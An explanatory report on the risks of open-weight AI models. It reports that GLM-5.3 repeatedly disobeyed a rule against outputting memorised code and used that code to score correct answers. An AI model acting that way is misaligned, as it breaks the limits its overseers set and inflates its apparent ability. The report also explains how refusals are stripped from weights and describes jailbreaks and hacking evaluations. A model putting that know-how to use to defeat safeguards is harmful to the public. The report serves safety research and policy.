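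The developer has to keep repairing flaws in the software that runs the model, securing the server and deciding whether to install each new version of the weights. When Mozilla asked developers what made open models difficult to use, the most common answers were the cost of infrastructure or computing (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%), and deployment, hosting or scaling (23%). Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Operational problems also distinguished developers who had abandoned open models from those who still used them.

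Legal responsibility is harder to share. The MIT and Apache licences exclude warranties and most liability, so a clinic whose downloaded model suggests a dangerous dose will probably recover nothing from the model's developer. The difference from closed providers is limited, because OpenAI's 2025 business contract also made customers pay for many claims over their own apps. But closed providers offer binding promises on confidentiality and reliability, and Mozilla notes that their services usually include security certification and support for American health-privacy rules. A developer who has removed a model's refusals may also struggle to persuade a court that they took reasonable care.

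The loss in performance depends on the task. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of Moonshot's launch post, reports that the model scored 65.7% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But on ProgramBench, which requires rebuilding entire programs, it scored 31.5% against 65.0% for a closed rival. A company that mainly answers routine customer questions may not notice the difference. Dheeraj Pandey, whose company DevRev makes customer-support software, told Gillin that open-weight and frontier models were almost equally accurate on DevRev's tests of business tasks.

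### A small security firm's choice

Consider a hypothetical firm with eight employees that tests clients' systems for flaws, with their written permission. One client is a bank that forbids the firm to send its source code to any outside company. The firm is comparing ordinary access to Claude Fable 5.2, verified access to Claude Mythos 5.2, and its own copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro:

| | Fable 5.2, ordinary access | Mythos 5.2, verified access | Kimi K3.1 Pro, self-hosted |
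|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Strongest general model, but a weaker one answers many hacking requests | The same model, available for most of the firm's work | Roughly three months or more behind, with some hacking data removed from training |
| Refusals | Blocks exploits and penetration tests | Allows authorised tests, with some errors | Probably fewer, and the firm can change them |
| Privacy | Anthropic keeps requests for 30 days | The same, unless Anthropic grants an exemption | Nothing leaves the firm |
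| Cost | Pay for use | Pay for use, plus the work of applying | About $500,000 for processors alone |
| Duties | Usage policy | Usage policy, staff checks and controlled devices | Own security, records, filters and updates |

Removing hacking data lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's own exploit test from 90.5% to 81%, but the older Kimi K3 had scored only 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On this measure, the firm should still choose the newer model.

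The hardware is a bigger problem. Kimi K3.1 Pro is built on K3, which has 2.78 trillion weights. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 1,390 gigabytes. Eight NVIDIA H200 processors have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so the firm would need a second set of eight. At the early-2025 price of $256,000 a set, the two sets would cost $512,000, before servers, electricity and staff.

Moonshot also sells access to the model for $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. If the firm's agents read 500 million tokens and wrote 20 million each month, the firm would pay $1,200 a month. The processors alone would cost as much as 35 years of that service. A small firm would therefore run its own copy of Kimi for privacy and control, not to save money. With the hosted service, the bank's code would go to Moonshot, which the contract forbids.

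A smaller open-weight model, such as Muse Spark Open, is more realistic for the bank. It has 816 billion weights and runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. The bank would first have to test whether the model finds flaws well enough and runs fast enough on those machines.

For its other clients, the firm should apply for verified access and ask Anthropic for the separate permission to test clients' systems. It would then get the strongest model without maintaining one, if those clients accept the 30-day retention. Ordinary access is useful for reports and secure coding but not for the core of the business. If Anthropic turned the firm down, perhaps because it was too new, an open-weight model would become its main tool. The firm would then need to check that a client had authorised every test, since no provider would be watching for tests that went too far.

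## Why refusals can be removed from downloaded weights

Someone who has downloaded a model can change what it refuses because its refusals, like its knowledge, are stored in the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Refusals are much easier to remove, partly because developers add them late in training and partly because they seem to depend on a small part of the network.

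### Knowledge first, refusals second

A model gains most of its core knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of learning to predict text. Refusal training comes later, in post-training, which turns the model into an assistant.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after post-training. They gave each model pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and the same sentence about Seattle. By copying internal activity from one statement to the other, they found the places in the network that determined whether the model called a statement true. In Llama 3.1 8B, these places were almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. The model's internal signal for truth also changed little, but its signal for refusal changed a lot. Simple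 facts about cities are a narrow test of knowledge, and post-training did add some new ways of representing them. Still, the results fit the view that post-training mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge.

Refusal training may change even less than this suggests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that it mainly affects the first few words of an answer, a weakness they call shallow safety alignment. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama 2's 7B chat model began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. The pretrained version, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When the researchers made each of its answers start with an apology and a refusal, that share fell to 2%, because the model had learned from ordinary text how a sentence with that opening usually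 continues.

Refusal training mostly affects the opening words of a model's answers. The example answers people write for it rarely start to help with a crime and then stop. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal also seldom gets far enough into a harmful answer for the training to penalise the rest. Once a harmful answer has begun, the model therefore continues it much as it would have without refusal training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on harmful examples, the first few words of its answers changed most, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88% after six updates to the weights. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and developers can train newer ones to stop partway through a harmful answer, but the experiment explains how a little extra training can undo much of a model's refusal training.

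### Recognising harm without refusing

As a model reads a request, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, and researchers can look for patterns in them that accompany a particular behaviour. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a single pattern largely controlled refusal in each of 13 chat models. Adding the pattern made a model refuse, and suppressing it stopped refusals while leaving most other behaviour intact. This led to abliteration, a family of guardrail-removal methods that edit the weights directly instead of training the model further.

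Researchers still disagree about how many such patterns there are. Some have found several, while others report that different patterns have nearly the same effect. In Llama 3 8B, one pattern dominated and smaller ones adjusted it. An attempt to protect refusals by defending one pattern may fail if there are others.

A model that has stopped refusing might no longer be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still tell them apart and answer anyway. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* using probes, simple statistical tests that detect a property from a network's internal activity. They built probes that separated harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. Although all the fine-tuning used harmless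 material, it weakened refusals in 84 versions, meaning that the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

At the end of the request, the probes worked as well on all 138 versions as on the originals, even on a version of Ministral 8B that answered 92% of harmful requests. Slightly later, just before the model began its answer, the activity for many harmful requests had moved towards the pattern for harmless ones in the versions with weakened refusals. At that point, the probes typically missed 39% of the harmful requests. The shift was larger in versions whose refusals had weakened more.

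This is the best evidence so far that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate. The evidence is limited because a probe can show that a network contains information but not that the network uses it, and because the study tested no model with more than 32 billion weights.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that pretraining gives a model internal representations of harmful content, refusal training connects these to a refusal, and fine-tuning disrupts that connection. They found that the signal for refusing still grew inside a fine-tuned model, but the signal for complying grew earlier and became stronger. A few safety examples restored refusals, and starting the answer with refusal-like words halved the rate of harmful answers without changing the weights. These small corrections would probably not have worked if the model had lost its ability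 to recognise harm.

The two studies differ on where the connection breaks. Guo and colleagues trace the failure to the last layers of the network, but Cao and colleagues could see the change by halfway through the network in five of their eight models. The studies measured different things, so both may be right, but the mechanism is not settled.

### Losing refusals by accident

Developers can weaken a model's guardrails without meaning to. Llama 3.1 8B refused when Cao and colleagues asked it how to rob a bank. After brief fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers, it began to outline a plan. When it was instead given the same amount of training on math word problems, it still refused.

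Training on general instructions weakened refusals much more often than training on narrow tasks did, perhaps because general instructions teach a model to answer whatever anyone asks. But developers can't rely on this pattern. Training on mathematical problems weakened refusals in one model, OLMo 2 13B, by 23 to 35 points. Results also varied by chance, with repeated runs on the same model and data differing by as much as 26 points.

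A small amount of fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's refusals. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that some models answered from almost zero to as much as 86%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. They found that randomly chosen examples, and even those whose effects conflicted least with refusal training, did about as much damage as the few unusual, high-conflict examples that earlier researchers had blamed. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters therefore has to test the model's refusals again afterwards, even if it has checked that the letters are harmless.

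### Tricks and permanent changes

A jailbreak doesn't change a model's weights. A cleverly worded prompt may get one user a harmful answer, but the next customer still gets a model with its guardrails on. The provider can then block the trick with a classifier, as Anthropic did in June, or retrain the model. It can also return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Training can also make models harder to trick. The 2025 update of the International AI Safety Report found that the success rate of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, had declined over time.

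Removing guardrails changes the model itself. The altered copy answers plainly worded requests that the original would refuse, and it keeps doing so until someone changes the weights again. Whoever makes the copy can practise in private for as long as they like, whereas the provider of a hosted model can study failed attempts to get around its guardrails.

The original developer cannot repair the altered copies, and anyone who prefers a model without guardrails has no reason to install a version with stronger ones. Popular models also spread quickly. According to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month.

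### TamperBench

How well a guardrail withstands tampering depends partly on how hard the tester tries, and earlier studies were difficult to compare because they used different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tests to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to eight billion weights each. Some had only been pretrained, and five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against attack. The University of Waterloo and the non-profit research group FAR.AI led the work, with researchers from institutions including MIT and ETH Zurich.

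The team tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless material, and the ninth disturbed the model's internal activity while it answered. For each pairing of model and attack, the team ran 40 trials with different settings to find the most damaging version. This mattered because a badly tuned attack can make a weak defence look strong.

An automated grader then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The researchers also tested each model's general knowledge and reasoning, and their main results include only attacks that lowered performance on those tests by 10% or less. Without that limit, the results would have exaggerated the danger. For example, one attack made Qwen3 8B comply readily but cut its knowledge score from 59% to 18%, and a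 model that impaired is unlikely to help anyone do serious harm.

All 21 models failed, each with a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. The unhardened models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by less. Mistral 7B Instruct had relatively weak safeguards to begin with, scoring 0.64 before any tampering.

Some models were slightly less harmful after tampering. Qwen3 4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the version that had only been through pretraining. It refused a little more often, and its harmful answers were less specific and convincing. Post-training had the opposite effect on Llama, whose post-trained versions followed harmful instructions more skilfully once an attack had removed the refusals. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, refused about as often as the larger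 models in its family but scored lower because its answers were worse.

Much of the apparent resistance was therefore a lack of skill. This may also explain part of the result for the best hardened model, whose worst-case score was 0.12 below that of ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its tampered versions refused more often, but the hardening had already reduced its knowledge score from about 45% to 18%. The other four hardened models did little or no better than the ordinary one under malicious attack.

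Larger models were no safer in a short follow-up. After one form of harmful fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 and the 8B version 0.83, where higher scores are less safe. Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3 8B 0.81.

TamperBench reports the most damaging trial for each attack, so its results show what a persistent attacker can achieve, not what usually happens when someone fine-tunes a model. The grader also scored answers on whether they looked useful, not on whether the instructions would have worked. Saad Hossain, who led the study, concludes in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that current defences do not appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe. His colleague Sirisha Rambhatla nevertheless calls open-weight models essential to AI research and accountability, and says the weaknesses may not be unique to them.

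### Less money and less skill

In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful requests. This required knowing how to train a model. The following year, abliteration made it possible to remove refusals without training, and according to Young, fully automated software for doing so is now public.

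The Financial Times tried such software in May 2026, in an investigation with the AI security company Alice. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the Financial Times removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removal used to take a more informed and persistent person, but "nowadays it's much easier for the average person". The software's developer said he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

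Google responded that abliteration is a known problem for all open models and that it tests its models rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses what its open models can do before releasing them and withholds any that pose a catastrophic risk it can't sufficiently reduce. Neither Google nor the person close to Meta disputed that the guardrails can be removed. Both companies rely on judging beforehand whether a model is safe enough to publish.

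The newspaper tested only one fairly old model, and the article does not mention how much ability the altered version lost. The test is better evidence of how little skill it takes to remove refusals, since journalists could do in minutes what had recently been a research project.

Young found that newer models were not consistently harder to strip of their refusals than older ones. He compared an older and a newer model in each of five pairs, gave every removal method the same limited effort, and counted refusals on 972 harmful requests. With methods based on the refusal pattern, the newer models kept between 1 percentage point fewer and 37 points more refusals than the older ones. With a different kind of method, the difference ranged from 26 points fewer to 34 points more. Only one difference, an increase for OLMo, was clearly larger than the variation Young would expect between repeated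 runs. An attacker who kept trying might remove refusals that survived his tests.

### What removal damages and what it leaves alone

Removing a model's refusals does not make it more knowledgeable. In one experiment that Young cites, removal raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but improved the score on a security task only from 46% to 50%. Removal can also make a model perform worse than the original, as when Qwen3 8B's performance collapsed in TamperBench, and some methods reduce ability much more than others.

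Removal can also change a model's judgement on subjects it never refused to discuss. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, with versions stripped of their refusals. Each model predicted whether shares on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall, and the study collected 21,600 predictions covering 60 companies over 18 weeks. The original models never refused the task, and each stripped model saw the same evidence as its original.

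The stripped models predicted a rise more often than their originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Both used fewer words of doubt when Fafuła asked them to criticise their own predictions. Gemma's stated confidence fell slightly, while Qwen's rose considerably. None of the four versions showed any skill at predicting the market.

Fafuła had registered his prediction about optimism in advance, which makes that result more convincing than the others. But he tested one task in one language, and the same publisher had stripped both models, so the shift could be specific to that publisher's method. One stripped model also came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, so he had to discard his first results and run the model again. Ordinary users would probably not notice such a fault. A company that uses a stripped model for decisions should therefore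 test it as if it were a new model, even if the work doesn't involve harmful requests.

A model can remain biased after its refusals are removed. Young cites a study in which a model's bias varied with the script of the text and persisted after abliteration. People who remove refusals to get neutral answers may therefore still get biased ones.

The results are least certain for the largest models. In a comparison of 24 open models that Young describes, size did not predict how easily refusals could be removed, and the best predictors were the model's safety training and its architecture. Researchers have also reported removal experiments on Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. But Llama 3 70B, the largest model in TamperBench, is about a fortieth the size of Kimi K3. Ordinary hardware cannot hold K3, so the Financial Times' ten-minute figure does not show how hard it is to alter.

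## What a model can do once its guardrails are gone

Removing a model's refusals can be much more serious when the model is strong, because a weak model answers dangerous questions badly even without them. A government or developer judging an open-weight release therefore needs to know how good the model is at dangerous tasks and how much of that ability its guardrails were blocking.

### Measuring the safety gap

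*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. The paper uses this term for the ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests, so refusals and wrong answers both count as failures.

Ideally, researchers would give both versions a set of realistic dangerous requests and have experts check the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and thought that publishing one could be a security risk. They estimated two simpler quantities instead and multiplied them:

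effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that it answers. To measure compliance, the team compiled 1,111 requests, 516 about cyberattacks, 312 about chemical weapons and 283 about biological weapons. An automated grader judged whether each answer complied.

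In an invented example, a model can do 60% of a set of harmful tasks but complies with only 5% of requests. Someone then removes its guardrails, which slightly reduces its ability:

| Version | Ability | Compliance | Usable dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Guardrails removed | 57% | 95% | About 54% |

The safety gap is about 51 percentage points. Removing the guardrails makes the model a little worse at the tasks, but it then gives eighteen times as much harmful help.

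With the guardrails on, ability hardly affects the result. A model that could do every task but complied only 5% of the time would complete only 5% of them. Once compliance approaches 100%, the result depends almost entirely on ability. If developers keep making models more capable and refusal training stays equally easy to remove, the first row of the table will barely change and the second will keep rising.

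Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widened with model size in Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. This is early evidence from two model families released in 2024, but the explanation is simple enough that the pattern probably holds for newer models.

The estimate is rough. Multiplying the two figures assumes a model is as likely to comply with requests it can handle as with those it can't. This assumption matters little for the stripped model in the example, because its result would fall between 52% and 57% however its ability and compliance overlap. Accuracy and compliance also come from different tests, which is a bigger problem. Choosing the right one of four options is much easier than writing correct instructions, and guessing alone would score about 25%.

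A narrow safety gap doesn't always mean a model is safe, either. Suppose another invented model has the same 60% ability but never refuses. Users can draw on all of that ability from the day of its release, so trying to remove guardrails would add nothing. Anyone who looked only at the gap would rate this model as safe as one with no dangerous abilities.

Developers have often published too little for outsiders to do the calculation. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models against someone trying to defeat the safeguards. Meta reported that it had assessed chemical, biological and nuclear risks but did not publish its methods or results. Alibaba published a brief safety test of Qwen 2.5 with its guardrails on, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations.

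### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

For hacking, some of the best open-weight models resemble the invented model that never refuses. In July 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, gave GLM-5.2 thirty plainly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop a working exploit, each lasting up to 300 turns. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious, and an attacker has no reason to state a malicious purpose.

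CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place throughout and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A copy without that training could be considerably more helpful with the malicious requests that GLM-5.2 refuses, but GLM-5.2 already did exploit development without refusing.

The main limit on GLM-5.2 was therefore its skill. CAISI measured this partly with ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the percentage of milestones reached, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

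| Tester | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2: 21.4% | Opus 4.8: 38.1%; GPT-5.5: 40.7%; Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2: 24%; Kimi K3: 32% | No exact scores given |
| Z.ai, August 2026 | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |

The third row comes from a news report by Baptista and Chen. GLM-5.2's two scores differ slightly, so small differences between rows mean little.

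GLM-5.2 also trailed on a set of difficult capture-the-flag problems, solving 39.3% against 65.6% for Mythos Preview and 70.5% for GPT-5.5. CAISI had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards for these tests, so the closed models' scores show what vetted users might get from them. Ordinary customers of Anthropic or OpenAI would have run into filters that GLM-5.2 does not have, so the weaker model could be more useful to someone without verified access.

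Kimi K3's 32% score on ExploitBench includes credit for partial progress. The model did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI found that the best closed models did so on an average of 20. On this evidence, Kimi K3 could help a skilled attacker with parts of an exploit but was unlikely to finish a difficult one alone.

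Kimi K3 did better in The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated takeover of a network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten.

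If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, someone who could try ten times would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. A real intruder may not get ten tries, because failed attempts can alert the people defending the network. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its builders made sure there was a route to the target, and the model starts with a foothold inside the network. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Many real businesses probably have systems like that.

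### GLM-5.3

Z.ai deliberately made its next model, GLM-5.3, much better at hacking. The company had it practise security tasks in controlled environments to improve at finding flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When Z.ai announced the model in August, it considered these skills serious enough to hold back the weights for two weeks.

In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws and confirm that they are real, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. But GLM-5.3 was clearly worse at turning flaws into working attacks, both on ExploitBench and in a timed test. In the timed test, it completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The extra four hours helped Mythos 5 more, which suggests that GLM-5.3 sooner ran out of tasks it could solve. The near-tie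 on CyberGym may partly reflect the test, because scores near a benchmark's maximum can hide real differences between models (Ho 2026, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*).

Outside testers confirmed the improvement. CAISI reported on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That is consistent with the ExploitBench scores, which were 21% to 24% for GLM-5.2 and 54% for GLM-5.3.

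Anthropic published the most alarming assessment, which compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Anthropic's figures as cited in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. By this measure, anyone could download roughly the ability that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners less than five months earlier. Anthropic had stronger models by then, including Mythos 5.

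The company also tested GLM-5.3's guardrails, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Most of GLM-5.3's hacking ability was therefore available to people who had not altered its weights, so its safety gap for this kind of work was probably small.

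Claude had an advantage in that comparison because a model on Anthropic's servers can have classifiers around it as well as refusal training. The result is therefore better evidence of what users of each model will encounter than of which company trained its model better. The user's experience is still the relevant measure for judging the risk of misuse.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its customers can switch from Claude to GLM-5.3 for less money, so it has a commercial reason to present a free rival as dangerous. Its account also makes its decision to restrict Mythos Preview look wise. Still, its main findings agree with those of testers who don't compete with Z.ai. Two governments found a large increase in ability, and Z.ai itself had warned about the model's skills. Anthropic's judgement that the weak safeguards "significantly increase" what malicious actors can do is less certain,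 because it depends on how attackers behave as well as on what the model can do. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their systems.

### How GLM-5.3 cheated

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based partly on real incidents. The model had to choose a route into a simulated network, coordinate steps that depended on each other, and recover when something failed. It refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it used access to one application to reach internal services, worked across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools to extract the target data.

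*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate test with less straightforward results. Irregular's researchers inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs they reviewed.

A model that remembers the original program can look for what has changed. Many real flaws have been in the program from the start, so this shortcut doesn't work on them. The test therefore probably overstated how well GLM-5.3 finds unknown flaws, though it is unclear by how much. In some runs the remembered code gave the model an early clue, but in others it only supported something the model had already found. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, and disconnecting a model from the internet does not prevent it.

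Using remembered code broke no rule in that test. In another, the researchers explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Such cheating is a problem for anyone who wants to use the model, including a legitimate security firm. A tester may have permission to examine only certain machines, and a model that ignores instructions could go beyond them. Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably such models obey restrictions before giving them more freedom.

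Memorisation does not explain the other results. Irregular's three completed scenarios required the model to carry out an attack in several stages, which takes much more than recognising a changed line of code. ExploitBench identifies the flaw in advance, so the model does not have to find it. This also limits what the benchmark shows, since a real attacker often has to find the flaw first.

### Tools, computing power and the newest Kimi

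To attack anything, a language model needs a harness, a program that gives it files to read, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs in harder software, but that a good harness closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, matched Opus in all the tests. It shares its base model with GLM-5, so its improvement over GLM-5 came from post-training.

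A benchmark score therefore describes a model together with a particular harness. A skilled group could get more from the same weights than a government tester did, and an amateur with poor tools might get much less. UK AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it did not try to optimise its set-up for them.

The cost of running a model affects how often an attacker can try. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was clearly weaker on that exercise. But on shorter tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker with many easy targets could save a great deal by choosing the weaker model.

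Those prices are for the developers' own online services, which keep customers' requests on servers the customers don't control. An attacker who wants to leave no such record needs hardware to run the model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on the same eight H100 processors that Llama 3.1 405B needed. A criminal group with some income could buy or rent those processors, but Kimi K3 needs far more hardware.

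Larger models are also harder to alter. On one server with eight H100s, the software that Dombrowski and colleagues released can remove safeguards from models with up to about 300 billion weights. GLM-5.3 is slightly over that limit, and Kimi K3 is about nine times the limit. Other software on bigger machines could alter larger models, so size is more of an obstacle for amateurs than for governments or well-funded criminals.

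Kimi K3.1 Pro's most striking result is still its 81% on Moonshot's own exploit test. Kimi K3 scored 33% on that test, very close to the 32% that UK AISI and CAISI measured on ExploitBench. If the two tests are about equally hard, K3.1 Pro has overtaken Mythos Preview and is near Mythos 5. But the tests may differ in difficulty, and a developer's test of its own model isn't enough to confirm that ranking. Government testers should test K3.1 Pro on the same 41 flaws and the same simulated network, both as released and with its refusals removed.

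### Biology

In biology, the evidence on open-weight models is older and more limited. The most thorough attempt to find out how dangerous a model could be made is OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The study covers gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. The researchers removed the models' refusals and also trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. They then compared the modified models with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed models.

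Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025. In both fields, OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" risk, the level at which it requires stronger safeguards. Gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capability available from open-weight models, but it did not advance the frontier by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

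OpenAI's study was better designed than a simple before-and-after comparison. Someone who can remove a model's refusals can also teach it new skills, which a safety gap calculated only from the stripped model would miss. But OpenAI was testing its own product before a launch it wanted to go ahead with, and the study can't show what a more determined or inventive group would achieve.

The reassuring result for gpt-oss is also out of date. Gpt-oss was safe enough partly because it was no better than what already existed, and the best open-weight models have improved considerably since then. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, so open-weight models may have reached the level that led several companies with closed models to add biological safeguards in 2025. However, a model can match another overall and still be weaker in biology.

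CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with sensitive biological questions. It answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models in the comparison. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. So, unlike with exploit tasks, GLM-5.2's refusal training did hold back some biological information, and someone who removed that training would gain access to more of it.

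It is harder to establish how useful that information would be. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were accurate, which Dombrowski and colleagues included in their calculation. The hacking tests are more informative because a computer can check whether an exploit works. A wrong laboratory protocol may look as convincing as a right one until someone tries it, and no responsible tester would try to make the weapon.

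Researchers can get closer to an answer without doing that. Experts could privately grade the answers of a model whose guardrails have been removed, and novices could attempt harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, with and without the model's help. Either method would give stronger evidence than a multiple-choice test. Until evaluators run such tests on current open-weight models and publish at least the overall results, estimates of the biological safety gap will rest mostly on refusal rates and tests of the models' apparent knowledge.

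## Safeguards designed to survive changes to the weights

Because refusal training leaves the dangerous ability in the model, a more durable safeguard has to keep that ability out of the weights or make the model hard to retrain. Some researchers accept that people will remove the refusals, so they try to make the model's answers useless once that happens. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any of these safeguards, so developers can only hope to increase the data and computing required.

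### Filtering the training data

The simplest way to keep an ability out of a model is to leave the relevant text out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and the others on versions of that text without material related to biological weapons.

Their filter had up to two stages. The first was a keyword search for terms such as "pathogen", which took very little computation and approved the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two of them. A small classifier could then score the remaining documents and reject those it rated as dangerous. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. For the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded everything the keyword search had flagged,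 including many harmless documents.

The team tested the models on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself. Many of the questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. So the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They performed as well as the ordinary model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

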